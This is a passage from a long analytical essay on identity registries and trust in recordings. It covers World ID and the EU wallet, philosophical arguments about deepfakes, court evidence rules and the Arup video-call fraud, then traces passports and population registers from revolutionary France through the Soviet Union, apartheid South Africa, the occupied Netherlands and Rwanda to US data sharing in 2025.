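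As with Aadhaar, the search for duplicates gets harder as the system grows. If one comparison in a billion gave a false match, the system would turn away about 2% of new applicants with 18 million people enrolled, and almost all of them with 8 billion enrolled.

Regulators have mainly objected to how the company enrols people. Torpey (2026) lists several decisions in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning after finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete biometric data collected there because it had used its cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The Philippine regulator made a similar criticism when it issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also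 acted against the project, though Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had lifted their restrictions.

A zero-knowledge proof does not address these complaints, because it protects people when they use the credential, after the Orb has already photographed them. A company that had to pay people to enrol would face the same question about consent, however private its later checks were.

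Preventing people from renting out a World ID or otherwise passing it on also takes more biometrics. In Face Auth, an existing method, the phone compares a new selfie with the image from the Orb. *BioBind* (2026) describes a separate draft design in which closed software in a protected part of a cloud computer would receive the raw face data, compare it and sign the result. If World adopts the draft, the check against renting will depend on a central service, although the proof shown to websites will remain private. Adler and colleagues warned that repeat checks of this kind would be hard to do privately and suggested that some issuers make credentials expire quickly instead.

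In October 2026 World made a version for Zoom generally available to business customers. It is aimed at frauds such as the one in 2024 against the engineering firm Arup, in which an employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call where every other participant was a deepfake. The software compares the signed face image from the Orb with a live selfie in the World ID app and with frames from the call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on that participant's picture.

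This check addresses the weakness Adler and colleagues identified, since it compares the face on the screen with an enrolled face. An attacker using a synthetic copy of a company director's face would fail it unless they could also present an Orb image of the director. However, the badge stays on the account for 24 hours by default, and for up to 30 days if the employer chooses, so a colleague may be relying on a check from the previous day, when the camera could have shown a different face. The badge also shows only that the participant is a person, not that the name on the account is correct.

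Torpey reports that the first firms involved include Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, and that investors in World's cryptocurrency, or their affiliates, are prominent in the group. No bank had publicly become a customer when the company presented its banking products that month. The cryptocurrency had lost about 95% of its peak value, and Tools for Humanity had told staff of layoffs in June. World ID works at the scale of millions of people, but it is less clear how much demand there is from organisations with no stake in the project.

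### What stays central

The table applies the three meanings of "centralized" to Aadhaar and the newer designs.

| Design | Who decides | Where the records are | Who can see a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, for online checks | One national authority | One national database | The verifier, intermediary and authority |
| EU wallet | Each state for its own residents, for the identity credential | State registers, with signed copies on phones | The verifier, and the issuer if they compare records |
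| World ID | One private operator | Iris data kept for finding duplicates, and a face image on the phone | The website, which sees a proof and its own code |
| Several personhood issuers | Each issuer, for its own credential | A separate list at each issuer | The website, which sees a proof and its own code |

These designs decentralize the checking of credentials much more than the storage of records. The EU wallet decentralizes checks partly through rules, and the others do so mainly through mathematics. The wallet puts a signed copy of a record on the holder's phone, but the state keeps the original in its register. World keeps the face image on the phone, but it must keep some form of iris data available to recognise anyone who enrols twice.

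Nobody has removed the central decision about who qualifies for a credential. Porcelli cites the computer scientist John Douceur, who showed that without a logically centralized authority an attacker can always pose as many people. Suppose a network admits anyone whom five existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets five false members in can use them to vouch for any number of others. To stop this, the network needs outside evidence that members are different people, and somebody has to judge it. Several issuers can divide that job, and a group of authorities can split a signing key so that none of them can issue credentials alone, but they still decide together who gets one.

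Competition between issuers may also be weaker than Adler and colleagues hope. Each extra issuer a website accepts lets a cheat open another account, so a site worried about fraud has a reason to accept only the strictest. If most large sites chose the same issuer, people would have little choice. The EU wallet offers even less competition, because a resident who distrusts the government cannot get the national identity credential from anybody else.

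Privacy also makes mistakes at enrolment harder to repair. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer may record that somebody has used a passport number without recording which credential it led to. If the holder then loses their phone, the issuer does not know which credential to cancel. Similarly, if an impostor enrols with false papers, investigators might discover the false application, but they could not list the accounts or recordings that the credential had been used to authenticate. An issuer that keeps the connection can repair such errors, but a court or a thief could then obtain its record of who holds which credential.

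Keeping that record safe does not help someone whose government refuses to issue a credential. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile state could deny credentials to dissidents, or block the equipment that a private issuer needs to enrol them. The state could then dismiss the dissidents' videos because no recognised person had vouched for the footage, even if every viewer could check a credential privately on a phone.

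## The case that trust never rested mainly on inspection

A viewer who receives a dissident's video without a credential can still ask who passed it on, how reliable that person has been, and whether other evidence supports it. Defenders of ordinary testimony say people have always judged recordings mainly this way. Testimony here means learning something because somebody says so, as people learn their own date of birth and most of what happens abroad. If these defenders are right, the decline of inspection harms people's ability to judge recordings less than advocates of registries suppose.

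In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues that a video from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence that an event took place, while the same video from an anonymous account is weak evidence, however realistic it looks. Harris thinks this was true long before generative AI, since people could already slow a clip down, use a lookalike or attach a false caption. The Kherson clip came from an anonymous channel, so a resident could reasonably have treated it as a rumour without studying the speaker's lips.

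### Rini: recordings keep speakers honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives the best reason to think that recordings added something testimony lacked. People can usually rely on one another's word because a speaker who misleads risks a reputation as a liar or a fool. Recordings strengthen this incentive to be honest. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording from her phone. He soon resigned. Recordings also discourage lies when nobody plays one, because anyone describing a public event knows that a camera may have caught it. Rini considers this constant pressure more important than the occasional correction, and calls the arrangement an "epistemic backstop", a safeguard for knowledge.

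Recordings can act as a backstop for testimony only if they are independent of it. Believing a painting means trusting the painter, who chose what to show, while looking at a photograph is closer to seeing for oneself. Rini fears that deepfakes will make recordings more like paintings, even if few people believe the fakes. Politicians would repeatedly call recordings fake, nobody could settle the disputes, and speakers would stop worrying about being caught on tape. Similarly, in Gabon in late 2018, opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed that a video of him was machine-generated. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

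Photographs have been easy to alter for decades without such a collapse. Rini replies that video has supported trust in them, because people who doubt a still picture ask to see the video. Video was also hard to fake quickly. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign said that no camera had captured its manager grabbing a reporter's arm, but journalists found two videos from different angles that showed it. The videos were convincing partly because nobody could have faked two matching ones so quickly. Current generators give forgers a much better chance of doing so.

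Rini admits that her account of the consequences is speculative, and her most famous example partly supports the other side. In 1974 Richard Nixon surrendered a tape from his own recording system on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Rini imagines him dismissing the voice as synthetic, but that excuse would be weak even today because he made the tape and handed it over himself. The recording of Fukuda is more worrying because it came from a private person's phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, and the public did not believe him. An official who said the same now would be harder to refute.

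### Fallis: fakes reduce what a video tells the viewer

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of signals to describe the harm deepfakes do. In this theory, a signal carries information about an event if receiving it changes the probability that the event took place. When fakes are easy to make, a video is more likely to show something that never happened, so seeing an event on video changes the probability that it took place by less.

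Suppose a Kherson resident thinks there is a 10% chance that troops are withdrawing. If they are, she has a 50% chance of receiving a video in which the governor says so. If they are not, and fakes are expensive, she has a 0.1% chance of receiving one. Once she has seen such a video, the chance of a withdrawal is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 98%.

If cheap fakes raise the 0.1% to 10%, the same video raises her confidence only to 36%. Skyrms measures information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so the video's information falls from about 3.3 bits to 1.8. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that cheap and easy fakes would leave videos "no more probative, than a drawing".

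But the chance of a false video differs from one channel to another. If it is 10% on anonymous channels and 0.1% on the administration's own website, the same clip should leave the resident 36% confident in the first case and 98% in the second. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and official channels can fail, as they did when hackers put a fake Putin on Russian television in 2023. Still, the argument is strongest for clips without a known source and much weaker for clips from a source with a good record. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares video with animal signals and reaches a similar conclusion, that false positives may become more common while the overall threat remains negligible. That seems too optimistic for people who get most of their news from anonymous channels.

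*Fake barns* is a philosophers' puzzle about a driver who passes through an area full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers whether viewers surrounded by fake videos are in the same position, and warns that a loss of trust would weaken the standing of all videos. Choosing videos by their source reduces the role of luck, if the viewer has good reason to trust the source.

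### Habgood-Coote: people trust practices

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini leaves out a third possibility between seeing for oneself and trusting one person's word. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, without knowing any of them. The reading is good evidence if those people follow sensible rules. Photographs work the same way. Newspapers and forensic laboratories have used digital photographs for years, although they are easy to alter, because their professions punish people who alter them. Misleading edits and false captions already broke the rules that deepfakes break. Deepfakes make video less reliable, as Fallis says, but they do not change the kind of trust it needs.

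Much of the evidence for this view comes from the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits containing "spirits", the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert put the heads of Communards on the bodies of actors and sold the results as photographs of their crimes. As late as the 1930s, a historian took them for real photographs of staged events. American newspapers routinely retouched their pictures in the 1880s.

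According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote draws on, press photographers won trust by publicly committing to accuracy. They followed the example of reporters, who had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a journalistic technique into an insult. This solution was mainly social and required neither detection software nor a register of cameras.

This history is good evidence that professional rules can make an easily faked medium useful. But the change took decades, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of current events in the 1920s. The rules also worked on people who had a job or a reputation to lose, and the operator of an anonymous Telegram channel may have neither. Habgood-Coote suggests other measures, such as taking down open-source deepfake tools and making "deepfake" a term of criticism. Removing the tools would be difficult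 now that capable generators are free to download.

Habgood-Coote was also reassured that most deepfakes in 2022 were crude. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise doubted that the technology was well suited to believable political falsehoods. This reassurance is now outdated, since viewers in the DF26 experiment could not tell one free generator's clips from real footage. The argument about professional practice does not depend on deepfakes being crude.

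### What courts ask for

American courts already expect somebody to vouch for a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering it must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. Usually a witness who was present testifies that a photograph or video shows the scene accurately. If nobody was present, as with many security cameras, a witness can explain how the system works. Lawyers may also have to establish the chain of custody, the record of who has held the file. The other side can cross-examine these witnesses, and anyone who lies under oath risks prosecution.

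These safeguards fail if a witness is willing to lie or has been deceived. The threshold is also low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has considered two changes. One, proposed Rule 707, was published for comment in August 2025 and would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. It targets evidence that everyone accepts a machine produced, such as a program's analysis of data, so it would do little about a fake presented as real.

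For disputed recordings, the committee drafted an addition to Rule 901 but held it in reserve. A party alleging that a recording was faked with AI would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. This seems a sensible answer to the liar's dividend, because calling a recording a deepfake would not be enough to trigger an inquiry. Comments on Rule 707 closed in February 2026. Under the usual timetable, which includes review by the Supreme Court and Congress, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

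Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well people judge evidence without these procedures. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each picture, and six image generators made imitations from the descriptions. The researchers then showed 20 pictures, half of them real, to each of 136 people without forensic training.

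Participants were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They caught 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest generators, no better than chance. They also rejected about 36% of the real photographs and 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and other ordinary flaws. Four general-purpose AI models accepted every real photograph but caught only 44% of the fakes on average.

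Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their test left out the testimony, supporting exhibits and chain of custody that courts normally use. The results are therefore little evidence of how often courts accept fakes. They are more relevant to refund requests and insurance claims, where a clerk may have only a picture and a short explanation. Even then, knowledge from outside the picture could help. One participant rejected an image of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomato because nobody would serve them together, while all four AI models called it real.

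Tan and colleagues conclude that courts should treat visual evidence as inherently open to challenge, and recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records. They also mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised its submission. A recording is a poor substitute for the witness, whom the other side can question.

### Corroboration by newsrooms and groups

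A newsroom can check a clip by asking the sender for the original file, speaking to other witnesses and comparing the clip with known facts. Reporters at Most compared the Kherson video with the military situation, and Lead Stories looked for other reports of the supposed San Francisco flood, so neither check depended entirely on how the footage looked.

Agreement between sources is valuable only if they are independent. Suppose two newsrooms would each miss a particular fake 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if one copies the other. As Harris notes, AI could supply many matching videos of an invented event, so a second angle from another anonymous account adds little, but one from a photographer an editor knows can add a great deal.

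Large groups can also pool what their members notice. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. In posts marked "guess", the poster already knows the answer and gives it privately to a bot, which waits 12 hours before publishing it with a score for the group's opinion.

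Of 898 such posts, 285 had both a confirmed answer and enough comments to score. The group judged 72.3% of these correctly. It caught 95 of the 119 generated items but also called 55 of the 166 real ones fake. Individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time, somewhat less often than the group. When Elmas counted only those comments, the majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with at least four of them and on 45% of the 20 posts with three, though both samples are small.

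Groups also raise false alarms. If the forum judged 1,000 clips of which 50 were fake, and made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 40 fakes and 315 real clips. Only 11% of its flags would be correct, about the same as for the DF26 volunteers. About 1.6% of the clips it accepted would be fake, compared with 3.2% for the volunteers. The comparison is rough because the forum judged different material, much of it still pictures. Over the year, the odds that forum members would call a real item fake also rose by about 16% a month.

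Most members relied on inspection. About 70% of the reasoned comments cited something visible or audible, and only 4% reported tracing the item's origin. Origin appeared in 21% of the bot's later summaries of discussions. Elmas takes this as a sign that one member who finds the source can settle the matter for everyone. That is plausible but uncertain, because the rules of the guessing game discourage members from posting the answer, while most of the summaries came from other posts, in which the person asking did not know the answer. Elmas also did not measure whether discussions that found a source were right more often.

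### The Hong Kong fraud

The fraud against Arup in early 2024 was a failure of inspection, though it may seem to count against relying on familiar people. The company had in effect let familiar faces and voices serve as its security check. Ferrara describes how the criminals combined a phishing message with a fake group video call, made from publicly available video and voice recordings. Once an employee in Hong Kong believed the others on the call were senior colleagues, the criminals moved on to ordinary instructions and approvals.

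A call-back would have tested the source of the request instead. Before sending any money, the employee would have ended the meeting and phoned the senior colleague on a number from the company directory, not one from the invitation. The criminals controlled the meeting but, as far as is known, not the colleague's phone, so the real colleague would have said there was no such request. This check does not require the employee to notice any fault in the video, so better generators do not weaken it.

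Call-backs are also cheap relative to large payments. If each one cost $50 in staff time, a company could make 100 every working day for about 20 years before spending the roughly $25 million that Arup lost. The rule has to apply to every payment above a set amount, because criminals can demand secrecy and a junior employee may hesitate to question a superior. A second person should also approve any change to the directory, since an attacker who replaced a number in it would receive the call.

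The company directory is a small registry. It is easy to maintain because the company hired the people on it and can correct a mistake by asking a colleague. Defenders of testimony can therefore accept some registries without accepting a national one, but they have to rely on someone's list when they cannot reliably recognise a person.

### When the source is a stranger

Checking a recording through known people becomes harder as the number of strangers grows. Thousands of Kherson residents could not all telephone the governor's office about the same clip. A journalist could call once and publish the answer, but only residents who trusted the journalist would benefit, and some might already have fled. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that generating a fake costs less than authenticating a recording thoroughly. Forgers can therefore produce fakes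 faster than newsrooms can check them.

Reputation can also mislead. Harris notes that some people considered the 1969 Moon landing a hoax even though trusted broadcasters showed it live. People who trust a source too much may accept even a crude fake from it. Better inspection would not correct either error, and a registry might not either, because people who distrust a government are unlikely to trust its registry.

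People whose word others already discount would lose the most. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans have helped victims confront a disbelieving public. Before recordings existed, they had to persuade listeners who were often prejudiced against them. Recordings never served everyone equally, and Habgood-Coote points out that manufacturers calibrated colour film for pale skin until the 1980s. But a video could at least support a witness whose word carried no weight on its own.

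Rini also doubts that societies can simply return to the habits of the 19th century, because nobody alive in rich countries learned to judge public events without recordings, and news now crosses the world instantly. Organisations can partly make up for this by getting to know witnesses and vouching for them. But a Kherson resident with footage of shelling and no contacts would first have to find someone a foreign newsroom already trusts, and under occupation or without internet she might not find anyone in time.

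## The case against central registries: passports, population registers and state power

A public registry could help that Kherson resident show that a real local witness made her footage, but it could also help the occupiers find her. If a government office had linked her signing key to her name, anyone who seized its records could look her up. Opponents of central registries therefore judge a registry by what its worst future owner could do with it. They also see a danger in peacetime, because officials often take a list they set up to identify people and use it to decide what those people may do.

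### Legibility and the authority to permit movement

Critics of central registries take their main concept, legibility, from the political scientist James C. Scott. According to his *Seeing Like a State*, premodern states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or identity. Permanent surnames, standard measures, land maps and population registers made societies legible by letting officials see from the centre what only local people had known. Scott compares a legible society with a modern beehive, whose removable frames let the beekeeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it.

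Legibility makes both universal vaccination and income tax possible. Scott objects that official records leave out whatever officials do not need, yet people still have to live by them. Courts and offices act on documents, so an error in a document can matter more, and for longer, than a truth nobody recorded. The people at the top also gain a view of society that nobody else has.

Scott's argument is more conditional than some of his admirers suggest. He traces many of the worst state schemes of recent history to an ambition to reorder society, combined with a government with unrestrained power and a population too weak to resist. On this account, a register is much less dangerous in a country with independent courts and a free press. Critics of registries reply that a register can outlast the government that built it.

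In *The Invention of the Passport*, the sociologist John Torpey argues that modern states took over the authority to decide who may move, much as they claimed the sole right to use force. Landlords and local communities had once made many of these decisions. To make these decisions itself, a state had to know who belonged to it, so it needed papers that tied each person to a record. In *Coming and Going*, Torpey describes states as "embracing" their citizens, meaning that they take hold of them as individuals.

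People may need official documents for more than travel. Dalberto and Banegas (2021), in *Identification and Citizenship in Africa*, mention birth certificates for enrolling in school and, in some places, certificates of local origin for attending university. Under such rules, the office that issues the certificate helps decide who gets an education, even if its clerks think they are only recording facts.

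### How the passport became permanent

The French Revolution tested this argument within a few years. Under the monarchy, people travelling inside France were supposed to carry passports, but a traveller who claimed to have lost one could get another wherever he was. The rules mostly burdened the poor, and in 1790 a newspaper writer named Peuchet attacked them as slavery.

On 21 June 1791 Louis XVI tried to flee the country disguised as a valet. His party used the passport of a Baroness de Korff, and passports of that kind often listed servants only by their job. When the National Assembly questioned the foreign minister, Montmorin, he replied that he signed too many passports to check whether applicants had given their real names. The weakness was in enrolment, as it is in many registries now. The deputies responded by collecting more data. A new decree required each passport to give the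 travellers' names, ages, descriptions and parish, and required its recipients to sign both the passport and a register.

The Assembly completed a constitution that September. It guaranteed freedom of movement, and the deputies abolished passports amid applause. But opponents of the revolution were leaving the country and hostile armies were gathering beyond the Rhine. In January 1792 a newly elected Assembly debated whether to bring passports back, as the responsible committee had proposed to do "temporarily". Le Coz, a bishop, argued that passports would let the police ask an unknown traveller who he was. Another deputy, Delacroix, thought they would protect honest people by certifying their good character. Stanislas Girardin, the most determined opponent of passports, wanted the law to expire after a year, because otherwise the Assembly might never be able to revoke it. The deputies rejected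 his amendment.

They did remove a clause requiring officials to mark some people's passports with labels such as "suspect", after the deputy Vergniaud objected that this would give slander a legal character. The remaining clauses were still enough to control who left. Travellers who wanted to go abroad had to have this noted in their passports, and in July, with France at war, the Assembly stopped issuing passports for departure to almost everyone except merchants. Within about six months, a paper for identifying travellers had become a means of keeping them in the country.

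Officials soon began to record loyalty too. From November 1792 they issued certificates of good citizenship, which state employees and later state pensioners had to hold. They could refuse one to anyone who showed a liking for foreign customs. Yet the same revolution had created civil registration in September 1792, partly because the Catholic Church's registers often omitted Jews and Protestants. Civil registration gave official recognition to people the Church had left out.

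Governments relaxed their controls during the nineteenth century, when industry wanted workers who could move. In 1867 the North German Confederation, the Prussian-led union that preceded the German Empire, abolished passport requirements for Germans and foreigners alike. Deputies complained that the old rules treated workers looking for a job as suspects. The law gave people the right to a passport if they wanted one. Police could still demand that anyone prove who they were, and the government could restore passport requirements when public order was in danger. The government used that provision against newcomers to Berlin in 1878, the year it banned socialist parties.

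Germany used the provision again on 31 July 1914, this time for people entering the country. Later that year it also required passports of people leaving, each with a photograph, a signature and an official's confirmation that the photograph showed the holder. Italy cancelled the passports of men who owed military service, an early form of large-scale revocation. In 1917 France made foreigners over 15 carry identity cards, with colours to identify farm and factory workers.

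Most of these governments had presented the rules as wartime measures but kept them in peacetime. Germany made its requirement permanent in June 1919, and Britain extended its controls in 1920. The United States Congress passed a law in 1918 to control travel "in time of war", and in 1919 it passed a revised version that covered only entry and dropped that condition.

In October 1920, delegates to a League of Nations conference in Paris hoped that travel without passports would eventually return, but because of security concerns they agreed on a uniform booklet. The Conversation's *When world leaders thought you shouldn't need passports or visas* traces later attempts to abolish passports. By 1926, when the Polish delegate Franciszek Sokal proposed abolition, most governments had adopted the new format. An Italian delegate defended passports because they helped workers abroad prove their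 identity and get residence permits. Experts considered a return to passport-free travel again in 1947, and a United Nations conference concluded in 1963 that abolition was not feasible worldwide.

A common format probably helped passports survive by removing some of the inconvenience that had made people want to abolish them. *Abolishing passports?* explores another explanation, that governments found it useful to limit political opponents' activity abroad by refusing them passports. Fear of revolution and new limits on immigration could also explain much of the change. Torpey's history is strongest on how controls return. After 1867, the German state stopped requiring passports but kept its power to identify people, so it could restore the requirement by decree.

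### Passports inside the border

In May 1930 a Soviet encyclopaedia still described passport systems as an instrument of the police state, unknown to Soviet law. In December 1932 the Soviet government introduced passports for use inside the country. Forcing peasants into collective farms had cut food production and set millions of people moving. Albert Baiburin's *The Soviet Passport* presents the passports as an attempt to escape this crisis, according to a review on H-Soz-Kult, a German site for historians. The authorities wanted to expel "antisocial elements" from the cities, above all peasants who had resisted collectivisation, and to tie everyone else to a registered place.

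Soviet townspeople aged 16 and over received a passport that recorded their nationality and social position, and officials stamped it with a residence registration, called a propiska. Nobody could legally work in a major city without one. Collective farmers generally received no passport and could not move to a town without permission. In 1926 more than four in five people had lived in the countryside. A 1953 statute still let rural residents leave home for at most 30 days, and only with a permit from the village council. The state began issuing passports to the whole population only in 1976 and finished in 1981.

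Soviet police could therefore control many people through their lack of a passport. Alexopoulos writes in *Passport System* that passports also helped the authorities remove Poles, Germans, Finns and others from the western borderlands. But the controls were never complete. Alexopoulos adds that in the early years many people forged passports or lived in towns without them. *The Myth of Managed Migration* (2017) argues that the rules affected people much as prices do, by changing the costs and benefits of a move. On that view, the passport made moving to a city more expensive and more dangerous, but people who expected to gain enough still went.

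South Africa controlled its Black majority by making them carry a document. In 1950 parliament ordered that every resident be classified by race. Two years later it replaced older passes with a single "reference book", under a law titled Abolition of Passes. The book held the person's photograph, tax record and employer's signature. Black South Africans needed permission to stay in a town for more than 72 hours, unless they qualified through birth or long employment there. The police could demand the book at any time and arrest anyone without it. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984. At Sharpeville in March 1960, the police killed at least 69 people during a protest against the passes. Parliament repealed the pass laws in 1986.

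The government had also planned a central bureau in Pretoria to file every holder's fingerprints, but the bureau fell far behind. People without the right stamp were still not safe on the streets, because a policeman could see that it was missing from their book without consulting Pretoria.

### The Dutch population register under occupation

When Germany invaded in May 1940, Dutch municipalities had a card for each resident that listed name, address, family and religion. When someone moved, the card went to the new municipality. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew a year later, on which each dot stands for ten Jewish residents. The office used the population register, the business register and the results of an order requiring Jews to report themselves. The map and lists of residents guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 Jews from the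 city. Scott holds the Nazis responsible for the purpose, and adds that a government could as easily have used the same knowledge to feed these people.

The register also made it harder to hide under a false name. A forged identity card might pass a quick check in the street, but an inspector who checked it with the municipality could discover that no such person existed. On 27 March 1943 a resistance group led by two artists, Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen, entered the Amsterdam registry dressed as policemen. They piled its cards on the floor and used explosives to set them on fire. The attack destroyed roughly 15% of the records, and sympathetic firemen damaged more by using too much water. The Germans executed twelve people for the raid. Deportations had begun eight months earlier, and officials in The Hague had other records of identity cards, so it is hard to estimate how many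 lives the raid saved.

*General Introduction Part II*, by the European Holocaust research network EHRI, compares the fate of Jews in three occupied countries. The last column of the table multiplies its figures.

| Country | Jewish population | Share who did not survive | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | Up to 75% | Up to 105,000 |
| Belgium | 66,000 | About 40% | 26,000 |
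| France | 320,000 | About 25% | 80,000 |

At the Belgian rate, about 56,000 Dutch Jews would have died, up to 49,000 fewer than actually did. The register cannot explain all of this difference, because Belgium also had municipal population registers and identity cards. Griffioen and Zeller, who compared the countries in detail, include the reactions of the Jewish population among the proposed explanations. Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants, and many had good reason to avoid the authorities. Civilian Nazi officials governed the Netherlands, where the SS had great freedom to organise deportations, while a military administration ran Belgium. Until November 1942, Jews in northern France could also try to reach a zone without German troops.

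Differences within the Netherlands support the same conclusion. The researchers Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that the proportion of Jews who survived varied widely between municipalities, although all of them kept the same kind of card. The register probably made deportation faster and hiding harder, but it is less likely to have been the main reason that so many more Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium.

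### Ethnicity on Rwandan papers

In Rwanda, the dangerous information, the holder's ethnic group, was on the identity document itself. *Rwanda*, a study of identity papers under Belgian rule, explains that the colonial administration distributed identity booklets from the second half of 1930, and that identity cards appeared only after independence. The booklets had 16 to 24 pages, and the holder's "racial" or ethnic group was one entry among many. Officials seem to have introduced the booklets mainly to identify men and check that they had paid their taxes.

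After independence, Rwanda continued to record people as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. In *Papers to Ward Off the Threat*, Piton (2021) argues that these categories let the new republic control the place of Tutsi in society and politics. In 1994 soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about three months. At roadblocks they demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards listed them as Tutsi.

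Unreliable papers did not protect people. Officials had long feared that Tutsi were obtaining forged Hutu papers, and Piton finds that people also checked identity in other ways, though the state remained important. Someone with a Hutu card could still be killed because of their appearance or a neighbour's accusation. Cards mattered most among strangers, in towns and on the roads, and killers often did not need them on the hills where families had known one another for generations. Ramapo College, in the United States, concludes that recording ethnicity does not automatically lead to genocide but can make it easier. Besides identifying victims, recording ethnicity can lead people to expect sharp divisions between groups and to react violently to anyone who does not fit.

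The government that took power in Rwanda after the genocide removed ethnicity from identity cards but kept the cards. *"Mundane Sights" of Power* (2016) describes them as one of several forms of everyday monitoring that the state retained and strengthened after the conflict. Rwanda is now introducing a digital identity based on photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. KT Press' *With Rwanda's New Digital ID, You Will Control Everything Anyone Sees* (2026) presents this as giving people back control of their data. Holders may be able to limit what a shop or bank sees, but the state collects the biometric data. It will deactivate the old cards after the changeover ends in June 2027, so refusing to enrol will be difficult.

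Leaving ethnicity off the card protects holders better than letting them choose what to show, because a militiaman can force them to unlock a phone and reveal their ethnicity if it is recorded.

### Persecution without a registry

Defenders of registration reply that governments also persecute people when they have poor records. In 1940 France had no national population register like the Dutch one. The occupiers ordered a census of Jews in the northern zone, and the Paris police turned the returns into a card index of about 150,000 people. The index took only months to create. In July 1942 the police used it to arrest some 13,000 Jews in two days, about half as many as they had planned, and many people escaped because someone warned them. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people between 1975 and 1979 without relying on a population register. It found people it considered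 class enemies by using informers and making people write accounts of their own lives.

Without official records, people may also be at the mercy of bandits or local bosses. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), argues that a state that cannot see its society cannot protect people from them. He concedes that a state that can see everyone cannot protect them from its own ideological terror, or even its clumsiness. Neither kind of state has been good at restraining its own officials.

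Identity papers have also saved lives. From 1922 the League of Nations issued Nansen passports to stateless refugees, who could otherwise have struggled to cross a border legally. In Budapest in 1944 the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg gave thousands of Jews protective passports, which Hungarian and German officials often accepted. These papers worked because some authority chose to honour them, so they are as much evidence for recognition by an outside body as for registration by one's own state.

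A government that wants to harm people can often find them through informers, most easily when they live together or look different from others. Records help it most when its targets live scattered among their neighbours with ordinary names, as many Dutch Jews did. A registry is therefore unlikely to cause persecution on its own, but it can help a persecutor find more people and leave them less time to escape. Registration can provide its benefits without recording every fact that increases this danger. For example, a birth certificate can establish a child's age and parents without recording a religion.

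### What cheap searching and linking change

For most of this history, searching the records took many clerks, who needed time and sometimes refused to cooperate or warned the people on the list. Computers removed much of this obstacle decades ago wherever two databases used the same personal number. AI can reduce it further by matching records that have no common number, comparing faces, reading handwritten files and finding people from plain-language descriptions. It can also infer facts that officials deliberately left out of the records. A program may be able to infer someone's ethnicity from their surname, home village and relatives, accurately enough for a government that tolerates mistakes. Rwanda's decision to omit ethnicity would then protect people less than it does at a roadblock.

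A government can link many records without creating a new national registry, as recent events in the United States show. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may share a record without the person's consent only if an exception applies, and a 1988 amendment requires written agreements for many kinds of computer matching. On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. He also sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to stop waste, fraud and duplication.

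The sharing soon extended to immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to help immigration officers find people's addresses. The officers requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied them for about 47,000. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns on the understanding that the information would stay confidential. In June health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security personal data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

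Courts restrained both exchanges for a time. A federal judge halted the IRS's sharing in November 2025. Another judge had blocked immigration officers from using Medicaid data from states that sued, but ruled that from January 2026 they could use basic details such as addresses. This supports Scott's view that institutions outside the government make a difference. Court orders offer less protection to people whose addresses had already reached immigration officers, because staff may still know an address after the agency is ordered to stop using the record.

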